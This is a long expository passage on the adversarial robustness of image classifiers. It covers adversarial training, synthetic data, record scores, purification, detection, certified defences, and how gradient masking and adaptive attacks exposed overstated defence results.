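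After training on one example, the weights are mostly noise. On a new image, most of that noise cancels in the sum, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.5 shifts each one in the direction that moves the sum toward the wrong answer, so the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling, and accuracy drops to about 2%. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to raise accuracy under the same attack above 99.9%. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved a more general result in 2018. In their model, one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

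More training data also improves robustness on real images. RobustBench lists two versions of a WideResNet-70-16 from the same 2020 paper. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the one trained with extra photographs has 65.87%. Variety helps even when the amount of training stays the same. In one such comparison, Wang and colleagues added a larger collection to the usual ImageNet photographs, and robust accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1%.

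Since 2021, many developers have used synthetic images instead of looking for more photographs. The best come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images, from a set of 50 million, while training a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD.

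| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on generated images did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so its images contain no new observations of cats or ships. They probably help because the network can't memorise 50 million images as easily as 50,000. The gain may be unusually large here because vision transformers tend to overfit small datasets.

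### The record scores

The next table tracks the best robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack. All rows but the last come from the April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, which used a slightly smaller budget for TRADES.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
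| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million diffusion images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Large vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 27 percentage points from 2018 to 2023 and by about 4 points in the next two years. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Part of their gain came from a better balance between network size and data. One of their smaller networks beat the 2023 record-holder by about a point with less than a third as many parameters. They predict that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling, and estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

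The 2025 result, by Wu and colleagues, is not on the leaderboard. They used fewer and slightly lower-quality synthetic images than Bartoldson and colleagues, so the network's design and long training probably account for the gain. Their record on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, is much lower, at 44.07%. The best CIFAR-100 result on the RobustBench leaderboard is 42.66%.

On ImageNet, at 4/255, the highest score appears to be the 71.0% that Wang and colleagues reported in 2024, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. The previous best was 59.6%, for the Swin-L network. Small differences between such scores mean little, because testers often attack only a sample of the images. Wang and colleagues compared scores on 5,000 images, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*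 (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for Swin-L on 1,000.

### The loss of clean accuracy

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered images after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate more than doubled.

Most papers on defences leave out the first of these numbers, so readers can't tell how much the defence lowered accuracy. *VanillaBench* supplies it for 186 networks from RobustBench. The first gap in the table below is the average difference in clean accuracy between these networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The second includes only exact matches, and the third compares each network with the best ordinary network of any design.

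| Test | Robust networks | Gap, same or similar design | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −12.01 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −29.47 |

Only two of the robust networks beat their matched ordinary network, both by about 0.4 points. But the averages include many old and weak defences, and none of the networks is newer than 2024. The ten most robust networks in the main CIFAR-10 test average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98.

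The matching is also rough. Of the 184 networks with a match, 94 are matched only to a similar design, because nobody had published a score for the same design with ordinary training. Even exact matches depend on how well someone trained the ordinary network. For the undefended WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench reports 94.78% accuracy, while the paper that introduced the design reports about 96%. Many robust networks were also trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts lacked, so the gap might be larger if both had the same images.

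### Is the loss unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that a robust classifier may have to give up accuracy, because some patterns that predict the label are too weak to remain reliable under attack. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches it 95% of the time. Each of 900 weak features equals 0.1 times the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift that average from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label, which makes its sign almost always wrong. The same change can't flip the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that has to withstand the attack must rely on that feature and is limited to 95% accuracy.

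Zhang and colleagues give a starker example, in which the label alternates along a line in stripes of width ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move a point into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

In the second example, though, the moved point belongs to the other class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. Tianyu Pang and colleagues made a general version of this objection in 2022. They argued that the trade-off may come from a definition of robustness that requires a constant answer even where the true label changes, and proposed comparing the classifier with the true label probabilities at the perturbed point. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can be both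 perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving every point within ε of an image that image's label.

This objection applies less well to the example with weak features. An observer who knew all the statistics would change their answer after the attack, because the 900 altered features outweigh the strong one, but someone who could see only the strong feature would not. If people likewise see only the strong features in photographs, a network that copies their judgements must give up some useful information. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 contains useful patterns that people can't see, but they don't show how much accuracy a network must lose by ignoring them.

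Much of the present loss probably comes from limited data and imperfect methods. On the leaderboard, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together since 2019. Wu and colleagues found that lowering β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.07% to 95.21% and robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.22%. On CIFAR-100, a different loss function, described in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), improved on TRADES by 2.54 points in clean accuracy and 1.12 points in robust accuracy with the same network.

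When the network and data stay fixed, improving either clean or robust accuracy often still lowers the other. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares methods on a small network for CIFAR-10. AWP gives 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy, while SOVR gives 81.90% and 49.40%. Their averages are almost identical, at 65.60% and 65.65%. *VanillaBench* avoids such averages because they hide which kind of accuracy a network has lost.

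### Perturbations outside the training budget

A network trained within an L-infinity budget also gains some robustness to perturbations measured with other norms. Wang and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained only for an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and tested them with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

| Network | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
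|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, 224 × 224 pixels | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| The same network, 320 × 320 pixels | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Billion-parameter transformer | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The budgets overlap, but each permits changes that the others forbid. In a 224 × 224 photograph, an L2 perturbation of length 2 can stay within 4/255 per value only if it spreads over at least 16,256 of the 150,528 values. An attacker can instead change only four values, moving each from 0 to 1, which is far outside anything in the network's training. An L1 budget of 75 allows the same change to 75 values. Such concentrated changes may be why L1 accuracy is so much lower.

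The second and third rows show that image size also matters. The L2 and L1 budgets stayed the same when the image grew, so the attacker could change each pixel less on average, which probably explains most of the improvement. Comparisons across norms are therefore fair only at similar resolutions.

Larger perturbations of the same kind can also defeat adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was as high or higher at smaller budgets but dropped sharply just above 0.3. The network still had good accuracy against L2 perturbations of length 4.5, which Mądry and colleagues thought large enough to confuse people. It was not similarly robust to the background changes that Gilmer and colleagues tried.

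## Input cleaning, detection and provable guarantees

Adversarial training builds robustness into the network's weights. Other defences clean each image before an ordinary network classifies it, or reject images that look suspicious. Certified defences prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer.

### Compression and random resizing

JPEG compression can remove adversarial perturbations because it discards fine detail, and perturbations within the usual budgets are mostly faint, fine-grained patterns. The compression divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 10, a pattern with a strength of 43 is stored as 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 44 disappears, because 44 also rounds to 40. If the perturbation raises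 it to 46, the stored value becomes 50, so the change grows from 3 to 10. An attacker who knows about the compression can search for changes that rounding enlarges.

A defender can also randomly resize the image before classifying it, which may stop a perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions from working. An attacker can respond by optimising the perturbation over many random sizes, as in the transfer attacks that use input variation.

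*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how input transformations, denoisers and detectors each seemed effective against the attacks known at the time, but worked less well against stronger or better-tuned ones.

### Diffusion purification

Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what photographs look like, to redraw the image without the perturbation. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built from a diffusion model. It first mixes the image x with random noise z:

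x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.

The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 steps out of 255. This is five times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, so the noise masks the perturbation but leaves the main shapes visible.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only bring the distribution of perturbed images closer to that of clean ones. However, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too much noise removes the image's content, while too little leaves the perturbation in place. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still lists the choice of noise level as an open problem, along with the risk that the perturbation misdirects the denoising process.

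On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 70.64% at 8/255. It doesn't assume a particular kind of perturbation. The next table gives robust accuracies for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. The last attack bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Slight bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
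| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

These scores depend heavily on the attack. An attacker needs a lot of memory to follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and many earlier tests of purifiers used approximate gradients instead. With the same settings, DiffPure scored 81.40% under an attack using approximate gradients and 70.64% under AutoAttack with full gradients. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They think the randomness protects the classifier, but it also makes the attacker's gradient noisier, so part of the difference may be because the random version faced a weaker attack. Later attacks designed for this defence, such as *DiffAttack* (2023), were more successful.

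DiffPure is also too slow for real-time use, because every image has to go through the diffusion model.

### Detection

A detector computes a statistic D(x) for each image x and rejects the image if D(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The statistic might be the distance between the classifier's internal activations for x and those for ordinary training images, the output of a second network trained to recognise perturbations, or the change in the classifier's probabilities when the defender blurs the image.

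Suppose there are two classes, D is the sum of the sizes of the changes in both probabilities, and the detector rejects an image if D is above 0.5. The classifier gives a perturbed image of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "dog", but blurring removes most of the perturbation and the probability falls to 0.1. Both probabilities have changed by 0.8, so D is 1.6 and the detector rejects the image.

An attacker who knows the statistic can add it to the goal of the attack. In the notation of the Carlini–Wagner attack, they minimise

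‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) + b · max{0, D(x + δ) − τ}.

The last term is zero once the image passes the detector, and the constant b sets how much weight the attacker gives to passing. With this term, the search favours perturbations that still work after blurring. If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 before blurring and 0.8 after it, D is only 0.2 and the image passes. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in 2017.

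False alarms limit a detector's usefulness even when attackers don't adapt to it. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of adversarial images but also rejects 1% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 images, it will reject about 100 ordinary images and, on average, 0.9 adversarial ones, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false. A fair test therefore has to count both the ordinary images a detector rejects and the adversarial images it misses.

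### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, whose answer is the class that f gives most often when random noise is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first exact account of how robust g is. Their certification procedure works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, classify them with f, and note the most common class.
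2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of that class under noise. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise, return no answer.

The certified radius is an L2 distance,

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of the distribution lies below.

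Suppose σ = 0.25 and about 90.3% of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". Allowing for sampling error lowers this to p = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.32 can change g's label, unless this is one of the rare samples for which the 99.9% bound fails.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. The defender knows only that f labels at least 90% of the original cloud "cat", so the other 10% could lie anywhere. In the worst case, it lies where the moved cloud gains the most weight, on the far side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For exactly 10% of the original cloud to lie beyond that boundary, the boundary must be 0.32 from the centre.

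After a move of length ‖δ‖₂, the share of the cloud on the "cat" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

A move of 0.2 reduces the share for "cat" from 90% to about 68%, so "cat" still wins the vote, and a move of 0.32 reduces it to 50%. Any other arrangement of the errors leaves a larger share for "cat", so the guarantee holds for every f, including a large neural network whose decision boundary nobody can describe. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be larger without further information about f, because f could have exactly this flat boundary.

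The example's L2 radius of 0.32 is small compared with the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than five times that radius. The guarantee of a constant answer covers every L-infinity perturbation only up to about 1.5 steps out of 255 per value.

More votes increase the radius very little. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95. To certify a radius of 1.74 with that many copies, σ would have to be at least 0.46, or 116 steps out of 255, and few small photographs are still easy to classify with that much noise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show how accuracy falls as the radius grows.

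| Certified L2 radius | Best noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one in the first column. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds, so the group tested only 500 images. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the classifier then declined to answer 12% of the time. An attacker can make it decline more often, even within the certified radius, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

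The underlying network also has to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images, while more recent versions use a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the image. This resembles DiffPure, but the defender repeats the process many times and counts the answers, which makes a proof possible. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes this set-up for ImageNet, with a classifier that labels 88.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces a remaining loss of accuracy to the diffusion model, which estimates the noise incorrectly and so produces images unlike the classifier's training images. Training the classifier to handle these images improved on the best previous L2 results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

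### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates what a network could output for any image within the budget. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with the lowest and highest possible values of each pixel and passes these limits through the network layer by layer. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2a − b gives a value between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can cause an error.

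The intervals are often wider than necessary because the method treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. But the method uses only the units' separate intervals, 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5, so it gives a range of 0 to 0.8. Over many layers, the extra width can make the bounds useless. Exact verification avoids this problem but is impractical for large networks.

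Developers therefore train networks to have tight bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss within the perturbation budget, whereas adversarial training lowers only the loss that an attack finds. Certified training makes networks easier to verify but less accurate on ordinary images.

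RobustBench lists one such network for CIFAR-10, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%. At 8/255, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two. The leaderboard's best adversarially trained network scores 73.71% under attack, but no comparable proof sets a lower limit on its robust accuracy.

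The most successful recent methods combine adversarial training with interval bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that progress has been smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially for larger perturbations. Most of those papers compared methods at a single balance between clean and certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range, older ones often did better than their published results.

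### Lipschitz networks and recent results

A third kind of certificate comes from limiting how quickly a network's scores can change. A function F has a Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of images. If L is 1, moving an image by a distance r can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2 · r. A network that gives "cat" a lead of 0.34 over the next class therefore has a certified radius of 0.34/√2, or 0.24. The calculation needs only one pass through the network and involves no random sampling.

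A large lead for the correct class guarantees little robustness unless the network also has a small Lipschitz constant. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56 gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to change its decision. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller perturbation could change its decision.

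To keep the constant at 1, developers restrict every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs. These restrictions long kept the networks small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to maintain them with less computation and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their results with those of the other methods.

| Source | Data set | Guaranteed distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
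|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, verifiable network | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

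Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results look close to those of adversarial training, but they cover much shorter distances than the 1.74 of a full 8/255 perturbation. On ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, smoothing had already achieved better results than theirs in 2019. Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be wrong, and argue that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high for security-critical uses.

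### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that a network's answer is stable within a radius, but an error in the program that computes the certificate can invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues describe such an error in the code for one kind of Lipschitz network. The code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 distance of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial images within that distance than the certificates allowed. A common source of such errors is a routine that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If the routine stops early, it underestimates the constant, which makes the certified radius too large.

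Even a sound certificate does not prove that the answer is right. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will answer "dog" for every image within the radius. Certified accuracy excludes such mistakes by comparing the answer with the human label, but it checks only the unaltered image. Like robust accuracy, it assumes that people would give every other image within the radius the same label. If they would label some of those images differently, a valid certificate proves that the classifier disagrees with them on those images.

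## How robustness is measured and why early scores were too high

A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. For several years, researchers published defences that seemed to keep half or more of their accuracy under attack, and others then used stronger attacks that reduced those scores to almost zero without enlarging the perturbations.

### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, presented defensive distillation, the early defence that failed against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The method uses two networks of the same design. The first relabels the training images with probabilities, so a badly written 7 might get the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1", and the second learns from these labels. During training, the logits are divided by a constant, such as 100, called the temperature.

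The group tested distillation with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. It also shrank the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, which the group took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes.

Carlini and Wagner found that the gradients had shrunk because distillation had made the logits about 100 times larger. Suppose the correct class leads another class by 5 in an ordinary network. The other class has a probability of at most about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If distillation raises the lead to 500, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The usual 32-bit number format cannot hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradients become zero too. But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change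 which one is largest, so this scaling does not move the decision boundaries.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the attack by dividing the logits by the temperature again before computing the slopes and making two smaller changes. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, although they had adjusted it to suit distilled networks.

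In the original tests on MNIST, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own L2 attack, the temperature had no effect on the size of the perturbation needed (a correlation of −0.05). They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and transferring them to the defended one. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised version.

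### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design causes this problem. They found three causes and a way round each:

| Cause | Example | Attacker's remedy |
|---|---|---|
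| A step with no useful slope | Rounding the pixel values | Use a smooth approximation of the step when computing slopes |
| Randomness | Resizing each image at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long computation, in which slopes vanish or explode | Redrawing the image in many rounds | Search over a different variable, or approximate the whole computation |

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they tested, shows how the first remedy works. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.62 and 0.66 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually doesn't change the code, so the slope is zero. The attacker runs the real encoding when computing the network's answer, but replaces its sudden steps with gradual ramps when working backwards to the pixels. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, but over many rounds they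 still lead to adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

They also listed five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- **A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps.** The longer search has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has all the same information and more, so the gradient must be misleading.
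- **Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.**
- **A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.** Every perturbation within a small budget is also within a larger one.
- **An attack with no limit fails on some images.** With enough change, an attacker can erase the object altogether.

A defence based on error-correcting codes showed the last sign. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every test image into the same grey square, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time. The developers still cited their results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

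A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

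### The defences of 2018

In 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, accepted nine papers that claimed, without formal proof, that their defences or detectors resisted white-box attacks. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, keeping to the threat model in each paper. The table gives some of the claims and the results of the new attacks.

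| Defence | Data set | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy on re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The researchers who proposed random resizing as a defence had considered an attack that accounts for many random sizes, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out the attack by averaging gradients over those sizes, and counted it as successful on an image only if the network misclassified that image ten times out of ten.

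The original results for thermometer encoding already showed one of the warning signs. The developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but images transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. The final accuracy of 30% was well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

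The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy, in line with the original claim.

### Adaptive attacks

In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how a defence works and designs the attack specifically for it. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this had stopped scores from being too high. They got past them all. The developers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

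The next table gives six of the results, all for CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others.

| Defence | Original result | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
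| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The group chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail. The drops in accuracy also differ in kind. Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. The underlying network already had an accuracy of 42.5% without the blending, so it accounted for almost all the remaining robustness. ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the picture, had an accuracy of 32%, lower than the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives the same type of network.

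Many of the original tests copied an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without adjusting it to the new defence. The test of mixup inference averaged several perturbations made with an attack that did not work. It would have been better to average the gradients at every step, before moving the image. Tramèr and colleagues did this with 50 steps of PGD, which was enough to break the defence.

A detector called The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits change in an unusual way. It could catch PGD images because the network classifies them with unusually high confidence, and Carlini–Wagner images because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes them across it. Tramèr and colleagues instead perturbed each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The simpler version of the detector caught only 17%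 of these images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary photographs.

### One defence from claim to collapse

Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and averages their answers. An extra term in the training loss rewards the networks for ranking the wrong classes differently, so that a perturbation that fools one should be less likely to fool the rest. Its developers tested it with many attacks and measured 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.01.

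Tramèr and colleagues noticed three oddities before running any experiments. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. The basic iterative method tended to be more effective than PGD, though the two differ only in where they start. The iterative attacks used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, but moving a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other takes 20 such steps.

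They then improved the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, which follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeating the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The first three changes account for 38 of the 48 points, and they only altered the settings of an attack the developers had already used. Adding more attacks to the original test would not have helped much, because several of the attacks already in it were similar to PGD and failed for the same reason. The second attack helped because it searches differently, starting from a misclassified image, as the Boundary Attack does.

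### AutoAttack

Most authors of papers on defences are not specialists in breaking them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built a test that needs no tuning, which they called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** adjusts its own step size, which removes one common source of error.
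2. **Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR)** uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and also aims at nine classes. It sometimes works on networks with masked gradients.
4. **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient at all.

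If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are the logits in descending order, the basic DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 5, and the first belongs to the correct class. The loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5), or −0.4. If a defence multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is still −0.4, so the scaling that protected distilled networks has no effect. The loss rises to zero when the correct class ties with another for the highest logit, and becomes positive when another class has a higher logit.

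AutoAttack counts the model as wrong on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first and second of four images, and another succeeds on the second and third. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but 25% when the two are combined. The table shows the size of this effect for four CIFAR-10 defences from Croce and Hein's tests.

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
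|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
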